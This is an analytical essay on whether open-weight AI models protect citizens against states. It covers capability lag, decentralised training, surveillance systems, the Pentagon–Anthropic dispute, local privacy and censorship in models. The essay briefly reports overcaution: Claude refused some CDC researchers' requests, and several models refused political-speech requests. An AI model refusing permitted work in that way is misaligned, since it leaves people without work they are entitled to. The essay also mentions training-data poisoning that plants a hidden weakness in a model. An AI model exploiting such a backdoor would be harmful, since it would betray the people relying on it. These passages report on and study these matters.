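An open model can trail the frontier by only a few months and still score well below it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on another index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. On 17 June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60. The lag in months shows when the frontier passed a given score, but gives little indication of how far it has moved since. Open and frontier developers have both released stronger models since June, so these scores are already dated.

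General indexes may also miss the skills that matter in a contest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The models had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

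AISI also placed the models in a simulated company network and asked them to carry out a complete attack in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. It matched a newer closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than separate tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. Together, the tests give a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

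Open models' lower prices partly offset their lag. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could therefore make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with a closed model. The extra attempts help only if failures are partly due to chance.

AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, and that ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. This seemed to suggest that open models would match the jump. But The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart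 tested K3 together, it was the best open-weight model yet at offensive cyber tasks but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and could not manage the hardest levels of a test on flaws in the Chrome browser. On this evidence, Amodei's estimate for hacking looks more plausible than the headlines about K3 suggested.

Open models are nonetheless far more useful than they were. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work when it caused a sensation in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. The lag also varies by subject. Open models are about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

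### Unreleased models and the state's own lag

These estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading labs do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It also cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Both problems make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

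Suppose a closed lab uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and the government gets access one month before release, as President Trump's June order requests. If an open-weight model matches that model four months after release, the public is five months behind the government and seven behind the lab. Open developers have unreleased models too, but citizens can't use them until someone publishes the weights.

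Citizens need to match only the best model their own state has, which may be well short of the world's best. Most governments have no frontier developer at home, and the suspension of Fable 5 showed that foreign customers can lose an American model overnight. A government in that position might use the same Qwen model as its critics, though it would have more computers to run it on. The lag between open models and the frontier matters most to people in the United States and China, whose governments have the strongest developers within reach.

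### What a few months are worth

One way to translate a lag into ability is to consider the longest task a model can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles every *D* months, a lag of *L* months means that the frontier model can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
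|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11.3 |

Suppose open models trail the frontier by four months, and the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months. When a citizen's open model can do a day's work, the state's frontier model can do two days' work. If progress speeds up until task length doubles every two months, the state's model can do four days' work, so the citizen's disadvantage grows even though the lag is still four months. This calculation is only an illustration, since task length leaves out speed, cost and reliability.

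For a task with a fixed standard, the factor soon stops mattering. If a closed model first became good enough in January to explain court judgments to tenants, a four-month lag means tenants can run an open model that does the same on their own computers from May onward.

By the time the citizen's model catches up, the opponent has a better one, and the delay can matter even more when events move quickly. An election campaign, a wave of arrests or a coup can be over in weeks, and a model that arrives four months later cannot change the outcome. If the state uses its model to find a way into an opposition party's computers in March, an open model that could find and close the same hole in July would come too late to keep the state out.

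The lag could be most damaging in AI research. Frontier companies can use more copies of better models to develop the next generation. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If Epoch is right, the leaders' progress would speed up before everyone else's, and the gap could widen even if their advantage in chips stayed the same. The leaders would also have more reason to keep their best models to themselves, which would leave open developers with weaker ones to distill.

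### Training over the internet

The main counterargument is that the public could train its own models. Decentralised training splits a training run among computers in different places, connected by the internet. Two of the companies attempting it, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, signed NVIDIA's letter.

In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips process different pieces of text and combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. Internet connections are much too slow for this. In decentralised training, each site works on its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes and average them. They communicate far less often this way, but their copies may drift apart between exchanges.

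Prime Intellect showed in November 2024 that the method works at a modest scale. Its INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens on up to 14 groups of chips on three continents. A common rule of thumb gives the compute for a run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

INTELLECT-1 therefore took about 6 × 10²² operations to train, and GPT-5 took about 1,100 times as many by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-5 took about 140 times as many as Covenant-72B, a decentralised model from March 2026 with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Covenant-72B used roughly 60 percent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. Better methods and data can now get more out of the same compute, but Covenant-72B's compute is still very far below the frontier.

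In May 2025 Nous Research began a more ambitious run, called Consilience, which was meant to train a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. Completing it would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the estimate for gpt-oss-120b. That figure was a target, though, whereas the other models here are finished.

Prime Intellect's later work relied more on the companies that decentralised training is meant to replace. In May 2025, it made INTELLECT-2 by using computers around the world to improve the reasoning of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. This kind of training suits slow connections because each computer can attempt problems by itself and send back only its answers. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect started from a Z.ai model and trained it on a single cluster of 512 chips.

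If the largest decentralised training run grew tenfold a year and the largest frontier run fivefold, the gap between them would halve each year, and closing the current factor of 140 would take about seven years. Participants would also need powerful hardware, since each site usually has to hold a whole copy of the model while training it. INTELLECT-1, for example, ran on data-centre chips rather than gaming cards. An open network also has to guard against sabotage. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which as few as 250 poisoned documents planted a hidden weakness in a language model. A hostile participant could try something similar by sending in corrupted changes to the model.

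Decentralised training is more convincing as insurance. If Beijing blocked exports of weights and American companies stopped publishing theirs, volunteers could still train new models good enough for many everyday tasks, and no government could stop them by closing one data centre. They could also keep adding new facts and skills to the best open model already in circulation. People in many places would keep some ability to make models, though these would be much weaker than the ones a state with a frontier lab could use against them.

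## What states have besides models: data, sensors and powers of enforcement

Even if volunteers trained a model as good as the government's, they would not have the government's files, cameras or police. A language model produces text, which has no physical effect until a person or a machine acts on it. Agents can damage other people's computer systems, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, but they cannot jail anyone. Unlike a rifle, which one person can use alone, a model is useful against a state only as part of a larger system.

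### From a record to an arrest

A government that wants to find and detain people goes through roughly four steps, starting with collecting information. Cameras and phones reveal where people go, and tax returns, health insurance and border crossings create records that people can hardly avoid. Agencies also buy data from commercial brokers, which can let them avoid asking a court for permission. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that his department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

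Next, the agency links the records to a person. This is easy when two databases share an identity number. Otherwise software has to compare names, birth dates, addresses or faces, and it can confuse people who resemble each other. For a face search, a rough estimate is:

expected false matches = photographs searched × chance that a stranger's photograph matches

If the chance of wrongly matching a stranger's photograph is one in ten million, a search of 100 million photographs will turn up about ten strangers. A larger database is more likely to contain the right person, but it also produces more wrong matches.

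The agency then ranks the results, for example by how likely people are to still live at their listed addresses, because it has too few officers to visit everyone. Finally, officials arrest someone, turn a traveller back at the border or order a bank to freeze an account.

| Step | What the state has | Can a citizen with the same model copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Cameras, purchased data, and tax, health and border records | Partly, from public records, purchases, leaks and observation |
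| Linking | Identity numbers and official photographs that connect its databases | Partly, because the model can compare records but the citizen lacks many of the identifiers |
| Ranking | Software and analysts | Yes, for whatever data the citizen has |
| Action | Police, border officers and courts | No, since a private person has no lawful power to do it |

Ranking is the only step at which a good model might make a citizen equal to the state. Neighbours could use one to sort reported sightings of immigration officers' vehicles and map the most credible ones. That map would help people avoid a street, while the officers' own map helps them decide which street to raid.

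### Immigration enforcement in the United States

404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, an investigation from January 2026, describes a tool that the data-analysis company Palantir was developing for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The tool, Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement, shows officers potential deportation targets on a map. Officers can open a dossier on each person, with a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

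404 Media drew on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony, so the basic facts are well supported. It is less clear how often officers rely on the tool, and neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security responded when Fortune (2026) asked how ICE uses it. Palantir also has a $30 million contract, running through 2027, to design ImmigrationOS, a broader platform for tracking immigrants' movements.

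Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reports that in January Medicaid officials improperly gave ICE data about millions of people, and that ICE passed it to Palantir. More than 20 Democratic state attorneys general revealed this in a court filing in July. They had sued the previous year over the data-sharing agreement. Palantir said the dataset had since been purged. A group of citizens could not have assembled this data with any model, because people had to give it to the government to get medical care through Medicaid.

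The tools also make mistakes. IBTimes UK reports that in October 2025, officers in Oregon smashed the window of a van taking a woman to work and pulled her out. They scanned her face with another app, Mobile Fortify, which returned two different names. Agents detained her and about 35 other people that day. A judge later criticised ICE officers for making so many arrests in Oregon that month "with little regard for conducting lawful arrests".

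Errors like these make the agency less accurate, but they harm the people it visits much more than they harm the agency. Suppose 80 percent of the addresses on a list are current and officers go to 1,000 of them. The agency wastes some time on about 200 outdated addresses, where households that have nothing to do with the case find officers at the door.

404 Media describes ELITE as using databases, a map and a score, none of which requires a frontier model. This counts against the skeptics' view that frontier compute is the decisive weapon. ICE's access to health records and its supply of officers mattered more to an immigrant in Oregon. The example doesn't support the case for open weights either, because giving the immigrant a better model would not have stopped ICE from getting the records or sending officers.

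### Policing in Xinjiang

China built a much more intrusive system in Xinjiang, a western region where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from many sources and picks out people for investigation. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app that connects officers to the platform. The app prompted officers to record details such as a person's exact height and the colour of their car. The platform also tracked phones, identity cards, vehicles and electricity use. It flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity, left their registered area without permission or carried a phone registered to someone else.

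According to a leaked official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform identified 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and criminally detained another 706. Together, these two groups made up about two-thirds of the people flagged.

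Police in Ürümqi, the regional capital, also searched phones for files they considered violent or extremist. They searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times over nine months in 2017 and 2018, according to Human Rights Watch's 2023 analysis of a leaked police database. They found matching files on about 1,400 phones, and more than half of those that Human Rights Watch analysed appeared to be common religious material, such as readings of the Quran. This is a terrible error rate if the police were looking for terrorists, but the religious files may not have been errors if the aim was to suppress religious life.

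All this evidence predates ChatGPT, and outsiders know less about how the platform works today. But the evidence shows that a government could sort a population and lock up many thousands of people without a language model. Xinjiang's system resembles ICE's in its basic steps. The two differ most in how people can challenge them. American states could sue over the Medicaid data and a judge could criticise the Oregon arrests, but the people sent to the camps had no trial.

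### States download open weights too

Older surveillance software works best with structured data, such as number plates and dates of birth. Language models can also process messages, social media posts and officers' notes, which people once had to read. Open weights give that ability to every government with a few servers, including those that developers of closed models refuse to supply.

In June 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military model they had built on an early version of Meta's Llama to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce them once the researchers had the weights. That November, Meta made an exception to its terms for American defence agencies and their contractors.

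In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to fix the code of a social media monitoring tool. According to the operators' sales material, the tool monitored Western countries for protests against China and sent reports to Chinese security services. OpenAI could not confirm that claim, but it found signs that the tool ran on Llama, an open-weight model that the operators could keep using after they lost access to ChatGPT.

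The same month, the Chinese state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that, it said, used DeepSeek to carry out support missions autonomously. This was a sales pitch and doesn't show that the vehicle works in combat. Procurement records are better evidence of demand. In October 2025 Reuters counted a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen.

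The American military wants open models as well. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, which the military can inspect and modify.

These governments value open weights for the same reasons that citizens do, and the lag behind the frontier may not matter much to them. Last year's model may be good enough to pick out every message that mentions a planned demonstration, because the standard for that task doesn't rise as frontier models improve.

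### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The developer of a closed model can at least refuse to supply it. Anthropic partly refused the US military in February 2026, over mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

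American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. The terms for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".

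Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued in emails to the department that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

Warren similarly argues that a standard allowing every lawful use leaves room for serious violations of civil liberties, and she writes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. In her letter, she asked whether the department used AI to analyse purchased data or to choose Americans for surveillance, and requested answers by 20 July.

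Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he thought might let him compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin noticed that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

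Anthropic did not agree. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On 4 March, Anthropic received the letter formally designating it a supply-chain risk. That same day, one of Hegseth's under secretaries was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

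Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, with opposite results. Lin struck down the designation made under the law that defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

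On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The judges accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might stop working during a military operation. They also concluded that he acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

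The military can therefore exclude Claude from its contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

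Not everyone thinks a company should have this kind of influence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports Trump's agenda, but the objection matters to anyone who cares about democratic control, because voters elect the president and Congress but not Amodei. A company can also drop its restrictions whenever refusing becomes too expensive.

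### How much a refusal restrains a state

Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude Gov, and it cannot alter the model or shut it down once it is on the department's systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The appeals court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

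The public is in almost the opposite position. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from everyone else in June, but it cannot shut off Claude Gov in the same way. A powerful customer can get a closed model on terms that protect it from the supplier, while ordinary people can get that protection only from open weights.

A refusal can still disrupt a government's work. The department lost the right to new Claude models under its contracts and had to remove the old ones from systems where people were using them. But it soon had alternatives. By 1 May it had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which sell closed models. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". The contracts are not public, so some may contain other limits. Warren has asked for their full text.

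Open weights therefore made little difference to this dispute, because closed competitors were willing to take Anthropic's place. Open weights would matter more if every closed developer refused the same request, because a government could still download a model good enough for surveillance and use it without signing anything. Without that option, a refusal by the American labs might be a serious obstacle for the many governments that have no frontier developer to pressure.

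This is a drawback of open weights that is easy to miss in the rifle comparison. A published model can give a poorer government an ability it could neither build nor buy, whereas a citizen's rifle did not help arm the king, who already had an armoury. But restricting open weights would not by itself restore the restraint. A state with frontier developers inside its borders may try to make them cooperate, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests.

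### What holds states back

States do not use all the power they have. The American military's figures only partly support the view that bureaucracies are too slow to turn AI against anyone. The U.S. Department of War says that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months, which is fast for any large organisation. They wrote "tens of millions" of prompts. If the total was 50 million, the average user wrote about 38, or fewer than two a week. Many may have tried the platform a few times and gone back to their usual work. Warren points out that the department offered only the amount of use as evidence of success.

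Agencies also struggle with software that others have set up for them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its researchers' requests until Anthropic and its partners helped fix the problem. The appeals court treated this as evidence that Claude might fail the military, while Judge Lin saw a minor technical issue. It is also a small example of how a government can have a powerful model and still not use it well. That gives citizens some protection, which should shrink each year as officials gain experience.

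Law is a more dependable limit where courts are independent. Judges have ruled against both ICE and the Pentagon in the past year, and no plaintiff needed a frontier model to win. But courts usually act after the harm. Palantir already had the Medicaid records when the attorneys general told a judge about them, and the woman in Oregon had already been pulled through the window of a van. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. In April, the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the designation of Anthropic after weighing financial harm to one company against interference with how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

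Legal limits are weakest where Congress has not legislated. An agency may break no law by buying location data, for example. Until recently, the labour of reading all that data gave people some protection, but language models remove much of that protection. Enforcement still depends on officers who are willing to carry out orders, at least until machines can replace them.

Citizens can also use models to examine the government's own records. So far, most of what the public knows about ELITE comes from people examining such records by hand. 404 Media obtained internal documents, published the tool's user guide and bought the transcript of the Oregon hearing, where an ICE officer described the tool under oath. 404 Media also reports that immigrant-rights lawyers have sued for the Palantir contracts, the training material and the agreements between agencies.

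If they win, they may receive thousands of pages. A local model could find every mention of a data source, compare versions of a contract and build a timeline, without showing confidential material to a company that also sells to the government. It would save the lawyers weeks of reading, but they would still need a judge to order ICE to hand over the files.

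## Models run at home against surveillance, censorship and manipulation

The clearest protection a local model offers is keeping confidential files away from an outside company. Advocates also hope that local models will help people get around censorship and resist manipulation by other people's AI. The case for local models is good on privacy and mixed on censorship. They could plausibly help against manipulation, but there is little evidence that they do.

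### A journalist with leaked files

Suppose someone in a ministry leaks 20,000 documents to a journalist, who wants to know which officials approved a contract. If she uploads them to a hosted model and asks questions about them, the provider's computers then have the files, the questions and the answers. The questions may reveal the most, because they show whom she suspects and how much she already knows. Stanley points out that providers can also collect the chats in which people treat a model as a therapist or a friend.

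A user can delete a chat, but the provider may have to keep it. On 13 May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve all its output logs. LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve?* (2025) notes that the order covered temporary chats and data that OpenAI would normally have deleted to meet its privacy obligations. It also covered chats that users had deleted themselves, according to CyberInsider's *US court orders OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT logs indefinitely*.

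The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI wanted to search the logs for signs that people had used ChatGPT to reproduce their articles. The Times first sought 120 million chats, while OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later resisted handing over even those, arguing that 99.99 percent had nothing to do with the case. The 20 million chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

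In January 2026 a federal judge upheld the order requiring OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats in anonymised form (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). He rejected both the company's privacy objection and its proposal to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March the magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

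Nobody in this dispute was trying to identify a journalist's source, and anonymising the chats gave users some protection. But a conversation about a leak is hard to anonymise. If only six people received a memo, a prompt that quotes it narrows the search for the source to those six, even if the journalist's name is removed. A government that wanted one reporter's chats would use different procedures, with different safeguards, but it could send its demand to the same company.

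The 20 million chats included none from OpenAI's business, education or API customers (an API lets other software use the model directly). The sample therefore left out the chats of a reporter using a newspaper's business account, but it might have included those of a freelancer with a personal subscription.

With a local model, the journalist copies the documents to her own computer, disconnects it from the internet and asks the same questions. No provider receives the documents or the questions, so a court cannot order one to hand them over. Investigators have to go to her or take her computer. She will usually know when they do, and she can call a lawyer and rely on whatever protection the law gives journalists' sources. A user of a hosted model might not learn about an order to the provider until much later, if at all.

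Sorting documents has a fixed standard, so a weaker local model may be good enough. But the user has to check the software used with it. A program that searches the web, sends crash reports or backs up its files online could expose much of what she meant to keep private.

### What stays visible

Running the model at home keeps her analysis of the documents private but does little to hide how she got them. If she met her source in a café, both phones may have recorded their location, a camera may have filmed them, and one of them may have paid by card. Her contacts may include the source's number. The ministry may have a record of who opened the files, and could identify the source without learning anything about the journalist's computer. States already collect a lot of this information, for example through the systems used by ICE and the Xinjiang police.

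A seized laptop is a bigger problem. It contains the documents and possibly the full history of her questions. If the model has produced a timeline and a list of everyone involved, investigators have less work to do. Encrypting the disk helps if the laptop is switched off when police take it and nobody can make her give up the password.

So a local model mostly prevents one new kind of record from being created. It doesn't reduce existing surveillance, but preventing that record is still valuable because people now tell chatbots things they would once have kept to themselves or told only a friend.

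### Privacy on somebody else's computer

Confidential computing could give people who don't run their own model much of the same privacy. Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. With confidential computing, both steps happen inside a protected part of the hardware whose memory the cloud company should not be able to read. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a signed record of which program is running there, so the provider can't quietly substitute one that keeps logs.

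The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a flaw in the design. The provider can still see who connected, when, and roughly how much data they sent. Another technique, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but it requires so much extra computation that it is poorly suited to large models.

The law could also limit what providers record. A provider may promise to delete logs after 30 days, but a court can suspend the deletion, as one did in OpenAI's case. A law against keeping most logs would protect people better, provided it also limited what courts could order companies to save. It would protect everyone who uses a hosted service, including people who have never heard of local models. But it would depend on the government obeying it, and a hostile government could repeal it.

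| Option | Who might read the prompts | Who could cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted model | The provider, and anyone who can compel it to share its logs | The provider or a government |
| Hosted model with legal limits on logs | The provider while it answers, and later only if it breaks the law or a court makes an exception | The provider or a government |
| Confidential cloud | Someone who finds a flaw in the hardware or software | The provider or a government |
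| Local model | Someone who gets into the user's computer | Someone who takes the computer |

A confidential cloud service could be the better choice for someone who mainly worries that a company or a court might read their old chats, since it can run a larger model. It would help much less for someone who expects the government to block the service.

### How a download gets around a filter

The provider of a hosted model can censor it either by putting a separate filter in front of it or by training it to avoid certain subjects.

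*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which DeepSeek's hosted R1 model received 646 politically sensitive prompts, almost all on topics written in Chinese, in February and March 2025. Sometimes the service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which looks like the result of a filter. A filter that runs on the provider's servers doesn't come with the weights, so it doesn't affect a person who runs the model at home.

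A local model also keeps working when a government shuts down the internet, perhaps during protests. It could help write or translate a leaflet, give first-aid advice, or explain the law on arrests as it stood when the model's training ended. But it would have no information about recent events unless someone supplied it, and it could not get a leaflet past a social network's censors.

### Censorship inside the weights

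Censorship learned in training is harder to escape because it is in the file that people download. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek R1 with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, compiled with the help of an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. R1 censored every answer on 66 of the topics, and two-thirds of its answers on the Great Leap Forward, the topic with the lowest rate. The researchers chose these topics because they were sensitive, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary user would run into censorship.

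R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. When it censored an answer, it skipped that step and usually produced stock praise of China or its government. In a larger set of about 10,000 censored questions, it refused outright less than 3 percent of the time. Someone who is refused an answer at least knows to look elsewhere, but someone who doesn't know the subject may be satisfied with a smooth official answer.

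A false answer can be worse still. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the questions, and the five American ones refused less than 3 percent. DeepSeek refused about 36 percent and gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, while the American models gave such answers 6 to 10 percent of the time.

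Pan and Xu suspect that regulation is an important cause. China's August 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and require public services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, ChatGLM, came out before the rules took effect. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. But the study is observational, and most of its models date from 2023, so it can't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

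How censored a model's answers are can depend heavily on the language of the question. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a US government test of an open-weight model from November 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. This fits the rifle comparison poorly, because an American hobbyist gets fairly candid answers while the heaviest censorship falls on people asking in the language of the country whose government wanted it.

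### Models from other countries

A reader in China might therefore prefer an American model, and an American who distrusts Washington might prefer a Chinese one. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The researchers asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found some censorship everywhere, including answers that omitted or played down important facts, but companies mostly seemed to tailor it to their domestic audience.

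American models also refuse some requests to criticise foreign governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten commercial models, most of them American, by asking for flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders. (Meta created the Board to review its content decisions.) On average the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 percent of requests about freer ones. The Board ran its tests from Australia, so the models were not responding to users in the restrictive countries. It could not tell whether the developers intended the difference.

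One of the ten was Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Llama wrote every flyer the Board requested against Donald Trump and King Charles but refused all five against Xi Jinping. In one refusal it mentioned that criticism of leaders could be illegal in China. Two closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests for political material, so a user who wanted a flyer criticizing Xi would have done better with either of them than with Llama.

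Some of the slant may come from the text that models learn from. Osmonbekov also describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers searched a public training dataset for state-coordinated media and found over three million Chinese-language documents. They further trained an older Llama model, which had seen very little of this material, on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers were then friendlier to Beijing than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. After training on 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, whereas the original model had called it an autocracy.

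### How far retraining helps

Owners of open-weight models can try to undo the censorship by retraining them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested how much information this recovers. They chose 90 questions on censored subjects that one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models answered especially badly, and listed more than 1,500 facts the answers should contain. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 26 percent of the facts when they asked it each question ten times.

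They then trained the smaller model to be honest in general, using examples unrelated to the censored subjects. After this training, its answers included 73 percent of the facts. The examples couldn't have taught it those facts, so it must have learned them earlier. Every method the researchers tried still left some false answers.

Retraining can also replace censorship with mistakes. The AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 on 40,000 prompts about roughly 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues gave it their 10,030 questions, all of which the original R1 had censored, and it answered every one. They also got the original model to answer most of them, and GPT-4.1 rated the original's answers more accurate than R1-1776's 58 percent of the time. In one case it faulted R1-1776 for calling the activist Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989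 Tiananmen protests. The judge was a language model and 58 percent is a modest advantage, but the result suggests that uncensored answers shouldn't be assumed correct.

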